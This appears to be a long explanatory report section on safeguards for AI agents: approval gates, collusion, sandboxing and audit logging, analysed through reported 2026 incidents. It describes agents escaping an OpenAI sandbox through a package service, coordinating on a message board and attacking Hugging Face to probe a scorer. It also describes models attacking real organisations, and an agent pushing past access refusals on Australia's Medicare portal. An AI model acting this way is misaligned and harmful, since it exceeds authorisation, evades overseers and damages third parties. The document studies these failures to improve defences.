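The gate relies first on its rules, which can prohibit a type of operation or protect a location. A deletion that fits the rules passes even if it is a bad idea. Anyone who can edit the rules could permit anything, which is why Clark and Wilson would not let the person who certifies a program also run it.

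The gate also depends on its own code being correct. Jing's whole system is 1,635 lines, short enough for a person to check thoroughly, unlike the operating system Anderson examined, but it still needs that check. It had four defects, all of which Jing found through testing, not design review. One was a programming error that made the system refuse some legitimate requests, so it looked stricter than intended.

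Eisenach and colleagues wrote L3M in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify mathematical proofs about a program. They proved, for instance, that an agent cannot grant itself permissions. Each proof covers a particular check, and the system still depends on parts the proofs don't cover, including the file system and the software that isolates programs.

The ledger is the other component Jing's gate depends on, because the system looks there to see whether an approval has been used. In the main benchmark, which ran cases one after another, the ledger was complete. When several programs wrote to it at once, records disappeared:

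| Programs writing at once | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Twelve lines were also incomplete, and the software that reads the ledger skips damaged lines without warning unless a separate check counts them. Jing fixed the losses by making each program wait its turn and confirm that its record had reached the disk. After that, no records were lost in repeated tests with up to eight writers, although each write took about 4.5 times as long. Without the fix, a lost record would leave a gap for the auditor, and if it was the record showing that an approval had been used, the approval would look unused and could work again.

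All of this assumes that the agent cannot alter the gate, its rules or the ledger. In Jing's design, the sandbox prevents such changes. During one early test with the sandbox switched off, two attacks reached Jing's live installation and deleted a protected file, which Jing then restored. The sandbox is therefore one of the gate's trusted components as well as an extra layer behind it, because without it an agent could attack the gate directly.

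### Agents that approve one another

Jing excluded collusion from the experiment, although it is the traditional weakness of separation of duties. An employee who wants to collude has to find a colleague willing to risk his job, but an agent may be able to send its request to another agent that runs on the same model, has the same instructions and approves whatever it receives. Jing quotes the risk-analysis company Kovrr as saying that agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests by passing them through one another.

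Suppose a company has five purchasing agents, and any of them may approve an order that another has written. Two agents handle every order, so even the dynamic rule that nobody approves their own order is satisfied. But there are 20 ways to pair a writer with an approver, and a bad order can be approved if just one of those pairs lets it through. If the agents have all read the same planted instruction, every pair may let it through. Adding a sixth agent raises the number of pairs to 30 without making any order safer.

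*AuthorityLens* (2026) proposes a measure of the difference. It counts how many parties must act together for each thing a system can do, then averages the counts. The count for payments is one if three agents can each make a payment alone, but two if one agent must write the payment and another must approve it, even though there are fewer agents. The measure also works for a single agent whose user approves its requests. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could achieve 53 percent of possible outcomes alone under one of its approval-based settings, and 100 percent with full access.

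The count can still mislead if the parties are separate in name only. L3M notes that in some popular frameworks where agents work by talking to one another, an agent has no authority distinct from its prompt, the text that tells it what to do. Calling one agent "planner" and another "reviewer" in such a system changes what they are likely to write, but not what the software lets them do. NIST expects organisations to enforce separation through accounts, access permissions and identity checks, so two agents that share a login don't meet its standard, however different their prompts are. It also expects organisations to look across all their systems, since a violation may span several of them.

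An agent that can create other agents could also create its own approver. L3M guards against a version of this by never giving a new agent a permission that its creator lacks, so an agent that cannot approve its own orders cannot create a helper that can. A purchasing agent can also get a bad order approved, without any mistake by the approver, if it writes the summary the approver relies on. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) therefore requires that the decisive facts come from a component other than the agent under review, or that the approving side collect them itself.

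The simplest way to prevent mutual approval is to use an approver that makes no requests of its own. Jing's gate only approves or rejects requests. L3M uses an AI model to review risky commands but gives it no tools, so it has no commands that the agent could approve in return. In a trial on 37 computing tasks, this review increased model calls per attempt by roughly 85 percent and text processing by roughly 50 percent, with no clear change in how many tasks the agents completed. About 2.4 percent of reviewed commands ended in a disagreement that a person would have to settle. The trial did not test whether the reviewer would stop an attack, and even an honest reviewer may miss the same problems as the agent.

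### Separating what agents know

Some duties can be divided without any approval at all. In another arrangement that L3M allows, one agent can read a company's private code but has no network access, and another can search the internet but cannot see the code. They communicate only by messages. If each message has a fixed length of k bytes, then

information about the code that can leak per message ≤ 8k bits.

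The researcher receives information about the code only through the messages, so it cannot pass on more than they hold, however much it sends to the internet. A 200-byte message holds at most 1,600 bits, and a hundred of them could carry 20 kilobytes. The limit fails if the agents share a file or can signal through the timing or number of their messages, and L3M does not yet cap the total. Like the bandwidth cap, this limit restricts the amount of information but not its content.

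The same approach can protect an agent from planted instructions. One agent, with no tools, files or network access, reads an untrusted bug report and answers a fixed question with "yes", "no" or "unclear". Ordinary software passes only that word to a second agent, which can act, and treats any other reply as "unclear". An instruction hidden in the report can change the word but cannot pass a command to the second agent. If the question is whether the report describes a serious fault, a false "no" may still leave the fault unrepaired.

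## Sandboxing: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Jing's gate relied on a sandbox to keep the agent away from the gate's own rules and records. An operator can set a sandbox's limits on processes, files and the network separately. People would use "sandboxed" for an agent with complete control of a disposable virtual machine that has no network connection, and also for an agent with few privileges on a machine that can reach the whole internet.

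A sandbox's limits can fail if the isolating software has flaws or is misconfigured. They also depend on every service that the sandboxed program can contact, such as a database, a shared folder or a server that supplies software. These services are easy to overlook because they run outside the sandbox and usually belong to another team.

An operator therefore learns very little from the word "sandboxed". TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scheme that scores seven layers of a sandbox, including files, network, credentials and logging, from 0 (no enforcement) to 4. A layer scores 1 if the program inside can ignore the restriction, and 3 if the core of the operating system enforces it and nobody can undo it once it is in place. Separate scores are useful because a sandbox may be strong on files but weak on the network,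 and an average would hide the weakness.

### OpenAI's test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack computer systems. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model, never intended for release, that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a weakness in software. OpenAI described the environment in a technical report that August.

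Each run took place in its own container, a type of sandbox that packages a program with the files it needs. The agents had no direct internet access, but they needed software packages, the ready-made components that most programs use. Computers normally download these from public sites. OpenAI instead ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package service, and let the agents connect to it.

This arrangement is an allowlist, which blocks every destination not listed as permitted, and it follows the principle of fail-safe defaults. But Artifactory itself had internet access because it had to fetch the packages. Many of the runs also used the same credential to log in to it.

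The shared credential caused trouble before the agents had broken into anything, because it let them write to Artifactory as well as read from it. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note there asking others for a missing file, and by the next day other agents were finding such notes and adding their own. OpenAI had meant most of its agents to work alone, but the notes let them communicate. Under least privilege, each run would have had its own identity, with permission only to read packages.

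### What failed and what held

When an agent tried to reach the internet directly on 9 July, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. Agents instead got out through the permitted package service by exploiting flaws that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about at the time.

The refusal shows that the allowlist worked as a permission check. It failed as a boundary because of what was on the list. The full extent of a sandbox is

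what the occupant can reach = permitted services + everything those services can reach

If an agent may contact only three services, but one of them can contact the whole internet, the agent may be able to reach the whole internet through that service. Whether it can depends on the service's software, which the designers of the sandbox may never have examined. The package service could make connections that the agents could not, so by Anderson's rule it needed the same scrutiny as the network controls.

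Some limits did hold, both at OpenAI and at the companies whose systems the agents reached. Those companies included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and Modal, a cloud provider.

| Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's outbound network controls | Refused a direct connection to the internet |
| Permissions on one Hugging Face server's credentials | Let an agent read about that server, but refused it wider listings and stored secrets |
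| Hugging Face's process for changing code | An agent altered a private repository and proposed a change, which nobody merged or released |
| Modal's separation of its customers | Agents took over one customer's application, but Modal said that its platform and isolation were not compromised |

Each of these limits stopped one agent or closed one route, but other agents found credentials with broader permissions and read stored secrets at Hugging Face. The proposed code change never reached users, although opening it triggered automated checks that ran some of the agent's code. The limits reduced the damage but didn't end the attack. Least privilege can't be expected to do much more once an intruder is inside and can keep trying.

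### Alerts and decisions

OpenAI had several chances to stop the work before the agents reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
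| 5 July | Artifactory had failed under heavy use, and responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began repairs |
| 7 July | The repairs were in place | Cyber evaluations resumed |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reported unusual use of Artifactory's credentials | Responders investigated and began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |
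| 20 July | Evidence linked the agents to an intrusion at Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face, blocked ExploitGym and cut off the research containers' outbound access |

The alert of 27 June went off the day after the agents took control of Artifactory. The responders correctly identified which evaluation was responsible and how the agents were moving through the network, but they let the evaluation continue. OpenAI has not published the on-call staff's reasons. Cyber evaluations are hard to monitor because agents that attack computers are doing roughly what the test requires, so somebody has to decide beforehand which attacks fall outside the test.

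The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. By then responders knew someone had taken over a service the sandbox depended on. They removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the flaw they had found and reported it to JFrog. These repairs were reasonable, but they protected against one known flaw, and the agents had already shown they could find unknown ones. Agents had internet access again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

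The alert of 19 July came eleven and a half days later. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion, partly by using a language model to sort through its security alerts, and had announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. The alert of 19 July was about OpenAI's internal systems, which the agents were attacking by then, and not about the intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI linked the agents to that intrusion on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company.

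### The scale of the attack

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages on the message board, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

The investigators looked only at events between 7 and 13 July. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, they had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the hack, to read the material. They don't believe that agent deceived them but cannot confirm this. The figures are probably right in scale, but the exact numbers may be unreliable.

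At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They reached administrator access in parts of the company's computing clusters, copied some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for its internal network, cloud accounts and staff messaging. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and the company checked its published software and found it clean. Hugging Face still had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and report the matter to the police.

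*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July. That is an average of one every 22 seconds, including over a weekend. A person who reviewed this activity once a day would see nearly 4,000 new actions each time.

This effort gained the agents nothing in the test. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had quickly worked out how to produce the answer to any task, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, in case it checked for cheating. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check.

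### Boundary, occupant and response

Three things went wrong, and OpenAI could have fixed any one of them without fixing the others.

The sandbox's designers treated the package service as a destination and missed that it could also be an exit. Someone could have found this mistake on a network diagram by following each permitted connection to the next. The fix, which doesn't depend on how clever the agent is, is to give the service a fixed set of packages and no connection to the internet. An agent that took over the service would then control only the package server, unless it found another link.

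The agents were also more capable than the sandbox's designers assumed. OpenAI said that it had tested and validated the sandbox. The same layout might have been safe enough with weaker models, and an agent's attempt to get out through Artifactory on 8 May failed. By 26 May, agents had succeeded. Willison (2026) noted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's release notes for a later version of Artifactory credit OpenAI with eight vulnerabilities. Anderson's warning about failed break-ins applies here, because a test shows only that the testers did not get out, and a newer model may be better at finding a way out.

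Persistence also made the agents more dangerous. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of these may be impossible. The 198 tasks make up 22 percent of the test but accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with a larger reasoning allowance were also more likely to join the board. Sandbox designers should therefore consider what an agent might do when it cannot complete its task and has plenty of time.

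OpenAI lacked a rule that a run must stop when an agent crosses a boundary, and someone with the authority and inclination to apply it. If on-call staff had stopped the run on 27 June and kept it stopped, the agents could not have attacked Hugging Face in July, however many flaws Artifactory had. A better alarm would not have helped that day, and the failure to act on warnings had little to do with the sandbox's design or the model's abilities.

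### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes agents that got out of their sandboxes without having to break anything. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. In six of them, a Claude model had gained access to the real systems of an outside organisation. Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed.

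An outside partner, Irregular, supplied the tests. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines had a live connection. Anthropic had asked the models to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of text. When the models came across real systems, they mostly assumed that these were part of the exercise.

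In four of the runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached several hundred rows of live data. It recognised each time that the system was real, and carried on. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It later concluded that its target was real and stopped without being told to.

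Spot checks would probably have missed the six runs, out of 141,006. An auditor who picked 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of including even one of the six. Testing the network before the first run would have taken far less work, because a single test can detect an open connection. Anthropic listed such a test among the measures that could have prevented the incidents, along with monitoring the runs as they happened.

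Anthropic considered its own case closer to an operational failure than a model failure, since its models used an open path and believed their instructions. That seems fair for most of the runs, but less convincing for the four in which Opus 4.7 realised the target was real. Anthropic itself also said that Mythos 5 went to greater lengths to publish its package than it should have.

The two failures call for different remedies. A stronger sandbox would not have helped Anthropic, because someone had left its sandbox connected to the internet. OpenAI's controls blocked direct connections as its engineers intended, so checking the configuration would not have been enough. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reported that Google and Meta have also traced incidents to test environments left connected to the internet, so leaving a connection open by mistake may be the more common failure.

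Another case involved no containment failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. A sandbox cannot restrict what an agent does online once the operator has given it open access, so any limit has to come from permissions on the systems it reaches or from the model's own conduct.

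### Safeguards that were switched off

Both companies were running their models without some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI had left out the classifiers that block dangerous requests, the standing instructions it uses in its products, and "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before the first carries them out. It also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not connected it to these evaluations. Anthropic had also removed its classifiers and monitoring.

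There is a good reason to disable a model's refusals during an evaluation. The evaluation is supposed to measure what the model could do if somebody got past its safeguards, and a model that refuses the tasks shows very little about that. But disabling them leaves the sandbox to contain the model without controls that normally help, when the model is most likely to attack it. The case for switching off the monitoring is much weaker, because a monitor that only watches and alerts people would not have lowered the models' scores.

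OpenAI later estimated how much the missing safeguards would have helped. In a new test, it ran the models with the instructions and software it uses in its products, and their tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also estimated that auto-review would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, and that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

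These estimates come from the company that had the incident, and it tuned its monitoring with hindsight. The figure of 100 is encouraging, but 700 agents took part in the attack, and a hundredth of that is seven. One agent may be enough if it can tell the others what it has found. OpenAI's staff did receive an earlier alert, on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and decided to carry on.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers.

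### Would a better sandbox have been enough?

Several outside experts blamed the containment. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quoted Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of the start-up Abundant Security, who thought OpenAI should probably have found a way to "air gap" the test, meaning run it on machines with no outside connection. Stephen Casper of Harvard said the test appeared to be neither well sandboxed nor well monitored. Both spoke on 22 July, five weeks before OpenAI's full report, and Saxe acknowledged that he did not know the details of the setup. The chief executive of Coder argued in TechRadar that the incident would have unfolded very differently with a properly configured sandbox.

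Ajeya Cotra of METR, who took part in the investigation, told Axios that focusing on the security of test environments is a "losing battle". A company can strengthen its sandboxes, she argued, but in six months its agents will be much more capable, and if they have the same motives they will look just as hard for holes. She wants developers to train models that are not motivated to cheat, and she wants common rules that are enforced.

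OpenAI's August report gives considerable support to critics of the sandbox. The package service was an avoidable way out, since engineers can copy the necessary packages into a closed environment beforehand. On 19 July, agents also used a publicly known flaw to take control of a machine underneath their sandbox. Neither failure suggests that containment had reached its limits. An air gap would have blocked the route to Hugging Face even if all the software inside it had many vulnerabilities.

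Cotra's argument is stronger for agents that do useful work. A company can test an agent on an isolated machine, but an agent that answers email or repairs a cloud service needs connections to other services, any of which may have flaws. More capable agents will presumably find more of these flaws. The operator can reduce the number of connections and monitor the rest, but can't remove them all, so it matters whether the agent is trying to escape.

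The model's conduct is still a poor substitute for a sandbox. Some agents on the message board refused to join in, and one described the intrusion as "clearly unethical". Another hesitated to attack a real company, then took a fellow agent's post of "GO" as authorisation. About 500 of the agents on the board did not take part in the attack, for whatever reason, but that did not protect Hugging Face from the other 700. Better training would reduce the number of attempts a sandbox must withstand, but the sandbox would still be necessary, at least until someone can verify that the training has worked on every copy of the model.

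### Independent layers

OpenAI concluded that no single control is fully reliable, so each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls that cover prevention, detection and limiting the damage. It argued that agents must then get past all of them at once.

A second barrier can greatly reduce the chance that any agent gets out, provided the agents work separately. Suppose 1,200 agents face one barrier, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70 percent. With a second, independent barrier of the same strength, each agent has a one-in-a-million chance of passing both, and the chance that any of the 1,200 does so is about 0.12 percent.

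That changes if the agents can communicate. The first one past the first barrier tells the rest how to do it, and all 1,200 can then work on the second. The chance that the group passes both is about 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent, so the second barrier only lowers the risk from 70 percent to 49 percent instead of nearly eliminating it. These numbers are invented, but the agents did share their discoveries in this way, so the message board may have done as much harm as the flaws in Artifactory. The agents could also work through the controls one at a time over several days, because nobody stopped them after they passed the first.

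Detection therefore makes a second barrier much more valuable. If responders end the run when one agent gets past the first barrier, the other agents never get a chance to attack the second. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03. Agents had read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets by 14:43, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. A pause 30 minutes after the alert, at 12:33, would have come more than two hours before the recorded time of the theft.

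Most of OpenAI's other changes concern the sandbox boundary. It removed Artifactory from the research containers. High-risk code must now run in a virtual machine, with separate network restrictions at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster. Further controls are meant to prevent a program from altering its own network boundary. When OpenAI trains or evaluates a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning. It is also building software that can shut down an evaluation across the whole company.

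Two controls are independent only if the same failure cannot defeat both. Two firewalls from the same manufacturer may share a flaw, and two sets of rules provide little extra protection if one administrator's password can change both. OpenAI's monitoring had a weakness of this kind. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* pointed out that the 956 secrets included credentials for the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool. The agents could reach these credentials, although OpenAI did not report that the agents used them.

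## Audit logging: an AI agent on Australia's Medicare portal

Three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent got into a government system in Australia. On 18 June 2026 it opened non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September.

IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of the incident. The company was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release, without the full safeguards of its public products. The agent's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria, using published statistics. It first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, whose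 access controls blocked it. It then tried the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to the agency Services Australia, and the access controls there failed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" when the portal blocked some of its requests.

The agent ran commands on the portal's server, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote its own files. OpenAI found no evidence that it reached any patient's records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for how it had handled its response.

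### Who held the records

OpenAI had records of its training and evaluation runs, and Services Australia had logs from its own systems. OpenAI found the Medicare access in its own records when it searched what it described as billions of past runs after the Hugging Face incident. Its security team had written up the access by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

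At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not emailed the agency, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

Public accounts do not say whether the portal's logs captured the access in June, or whether anybody looked at them before September. The agency had some logs, because its staff were still going through them on 18 September to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI reported. The government's review may have answered both questions, but according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), ministers released its 18 recommendations without its findings. The agency needs to record more if the logs missed the access, but recording more would not help if they captured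 it and nobody noticed.

### From record to response

A log reduces harm only if five things happen in order:

1. The system captures the event. OpenAI's records did so.
2. The entry identifies who or what acted. OpenAI could match the access to one of its own runs. The agent had used no private account on the portal, so the portal had no user name to record.
3. Nobody can change the entry afterwards. The agent could run commands and write files on the portal's server, so a log on the same server might have been within its reach. Public accounts do not say where the agency kept its logs.
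4. Somebody reads the entry and understands it.
5. Somebody acts while there is still harm to prevent.

If each of the five steps works 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence works only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). Improving one step achieves little if another nearly always fails.

In the Medicare case, the delay was in reading the logs and acting on them. The portal stayed online for 88 days after the access, which happened at around 4 or 5 am on 19 June, Australian time.

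| Period in 2026 | Length | State of affairs |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI had the records but had not found the access in them |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew and had not told Australia |
| 10 to 11 September | 35½ hours | OpenAI's email lay unread in an inbox |
| 11 to 15 September | About four days | The agency confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline |

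OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 88 days. Kwon told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but now thinks it is better to notify people with partial information. Notifying early seems right when the flaw is in somebody else's system, since the owner can close a website without knowing everything an intruder did there. OpenAI also had an opportunity to raise the matter earlier. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, following the Guardian, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, nine days before the email.

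The email went to an inbox for public reports of security flaws, which the agency checked once a day. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, Kwon said staff had seen the matter as technical and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. The agency had a security operations centre working around the clock, but the centre's routine did not cover that inbox.

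The email's contents took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. That delay did less harm than the earlier ones, because the agency had taken the portal offline four days before. But it may have mattered to other agencies, because the National Office of Cyber Security also learned of the breach only on 19 September. If the office had known earlier, it could have asked them to check their logs sooner.

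### Faster than the damage

A log prevents nothing by itself. The most it can do is help somebody prevent the harm that has yet to happen:

harm a log can prevent = harm still to come when somebody acts on it

To interrupt the agent on 19 June, somebody would have had to notice and respond before dawn, while it was still active. A response 88 days later could not undo anything the agent had done, but taking the portal offline stopped anyone else from using the same flaw. It is not publicly known whether anyone else had used it in the meantime.

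*Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, an advisory from the Australian government's Protective Security Policy Framework, warned that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation is falling from days to hours (iTnews, *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*). If so, checking an inbox once a day is too slow even when the check works. The advisory also listed old systems among the weaknesses that AI makes more dangerous. The Medicare portal was one such system, and the responsible minister has asked for its data to be moved to a newer platform.

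Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors training runs as they happen, with an alarm if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. He said this had allowed OpenAI to alert the government of New South Wales to another case within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is a single case and the figure is OpenAI's own. Staff must also still act on the alarm, and OpenAI's staff had let a run continue after the alert of 27 June.

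### Which agent acted

Someone acting on a log entry needs to know which agent to stop. Operators often give many agents one login because it is easier to set up, as OpenAI did with the package service its test agents used. If 40 agents share an account and one of them deletes a customer's files, the log shows only that the account did it. The operator can then either cut off all 40, including 39 that are doing useful work, or leave the one that deleted the files running while somebody investigates.

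In February 2026 NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on this problem, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST requested comments on, among other things, how organisations can protect the records of an agent's actions from tampering and trace each action to the person who authorised it. The paper imposes no requirements.

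An audit log has to identify an agent in more detail than an employee, because thousands of copies with the same model name may be running at once. A useful entry would record the particular run, the model version, the person or organisation the agent was working for, and the permission it used. The operator can use the run to stop the right agent and the version to look for the same behaviour in other copies.

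These measures work only inside an organisation that issues the identities. To Services Australia, OpenAI's agent was an anonymous visitor. The portal might have recorded a network address, but only OpenAI could connect the visit to a model and a task. A public mapping tool at the New South Wales crime statistics bureau supplies the credentials for requests from visitors' browsers. OpenAI's agent used that tool, so the credentials alone would not have distinguished it from other visitors.

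### Records that look normal

Even a complete log with every agent correctly named may not reveal harm. In the sales folder example, the entry for deleting an original looks the same as the entry for deleting a duplicate, because the log does not show whether anyone still needed the file. Harmful output is even harder to find in a log. The log would show that the agent delivered a summary to the finance director at 9:14, but not the inflated revenue figure in that summary.

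The Australian government and OpenAI gave different accounts of the same agent activity. When the government announced the breach on 24 September, Marles said that the agents' dealings with the three other agencies, in New South Wales, Victoria and the Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared "entirely normal" and had involved only public information. Four days later, OpenAI said that the New South Wales system had returned configuration details and operational logs. In Victoria, it said, agents had used an access key they found to retrieve survey statistics and settings, and it was unclear how much of this should have been accessible.

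Both accounts could accurately describe the same log entries. If a system answers a request because its settings allow it, the log will show an ordinary, successful request. The agency that owns the data has to judge whether the settings should have allowed it.

Refusals are easier to spot. If an agent is refused several times and then succeeds, software can look for that pattern without understanding the task. In June, however, the failed attempts were at the Institute of Health and Welfare, and the successful one, shortly afterwards, was at Services Australia. Each agency's logs could show only its own part of this, so somebody would have had to compare them.

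### The agent's own account

Agents also leave a running transcript of their work, which includes the task, the model's written reasoning, its requests to tools and the tools' replies. Some of these parts deserve more trust than others, although people sometimes treat the whole transcript as a log.

The software around the model records the requests and replies. If it stores them where the agent cannot write, they are a true audit log. The model writes the reasoning and any closing summary. These are often useful because they can suggest why an agent took a step that the log only lists. But they are claims by the system under investigation, and they can be wrong without any intent to deceive, as when Replit's agent told its user that a rollback would not work.

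If an agent writes in its summary that it consulted only public tables, but the log of its requests includes a settings file, the investigator should believe the log. That log also has gaps, because one command can start a program that takes many actions on another machine. The other machine's log can fill these gaps. If the two logs agree, the agent could have falsified the account of what it did only by altering records in two organisations.

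Australia's government initially had to rely heavily on what OpenAI told it. OpenAI wrote in its email of 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and a briefing for the minister on 18 September repeated this. But ten days later, OpenAI listed credentials in its public statement among the things the model had retrieved. Public accounts do not explain the change. The change matters because a stolen credential may still work after the original flaw is fixed, so its owner needs to replace it quickly.

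According to HotNews.ro, OpenAI's legal and security teams used AI to help write the email, and people reviewed it before sending it. A model therefore helped describe what another model had done, which is a good reason for the recipient to ask for the underlying records. OpenAI offered to provide supporting evidence. Nothing published links the use of AI in the email to the discrepancy over credentials.

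The volume of records makes this sort of dependence hard to avoid. OpenAI has said that it is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents, and that the review costs more than US$500,000 a day. If all of the data were plain text, one person would need some 60 million years of non-stop reading to get through it. OpenAI therefore uses AI models to read it, which makes those models trusted components of its audit process. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had looked through "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar Australian cases. This is reassuring, but such a search misses any incident that the transcripts don't contain or that the search doesn't recognise. Government agencies could test the result by searching their own logs.

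### What logs deter

Logs also prevent some harm by deterring people. A clerk who knows that an auditor will see every payment may decide not to steal, because he expects to lose his salary, his reputation and possibly his liberty if he is caught.

No comparable evidence shows that logs deter an AI model. OpenAI was keeping records of the agent's run in June, and the agent carried on past the portal's refusals. It is unclear from public accounts whether the model had any information about the records, so this is not a fair test. A better test would give a model the same tasks with and without a notice that somebody reviews the log, and count the unauthorised actions. Even if the notice reduced them, it might have worked as a reminder of the rules rather than a threat. The result also might not hold where the model concluded that nobody was recording.

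An operator should therefore not expect logging to deter an agent. Deterrence may still work on the people who build and run the agent, and much of Australia's response is aimed at them. The review recommended that officials consider a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, argued for criminal liability, saying the companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reported that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare incident.

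OpenAI found the Medicare access because it had kept its records and chose to search them. A company that expects to be prosecuted for what it finds has a reason to keep fewer records and search them less. This may be why the review also recommended exploring legal protections for developers that disclose incidents and near misses.

A duty to report would more directly address the 29 days that OpenAI waited. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that the government will require AI companies to report such incidents immediately. But the recommendation is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, and ministers plan to introduce legislation in 2027. Fortune (2026) reported that no American law requires such disclosure, while EU rules give developers of the most powerful general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious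 incident, and two days for the worst. A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI looked.

### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes logging compulsory for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure. Article 12 requires that these systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify when a system may present a risk or has been substantially modified. They must also help the provider monitor the system after sale and the organisation using it monitor its operation. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the log must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the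 people who verified the result.

These duties were to begin in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI systems that are part of certain products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

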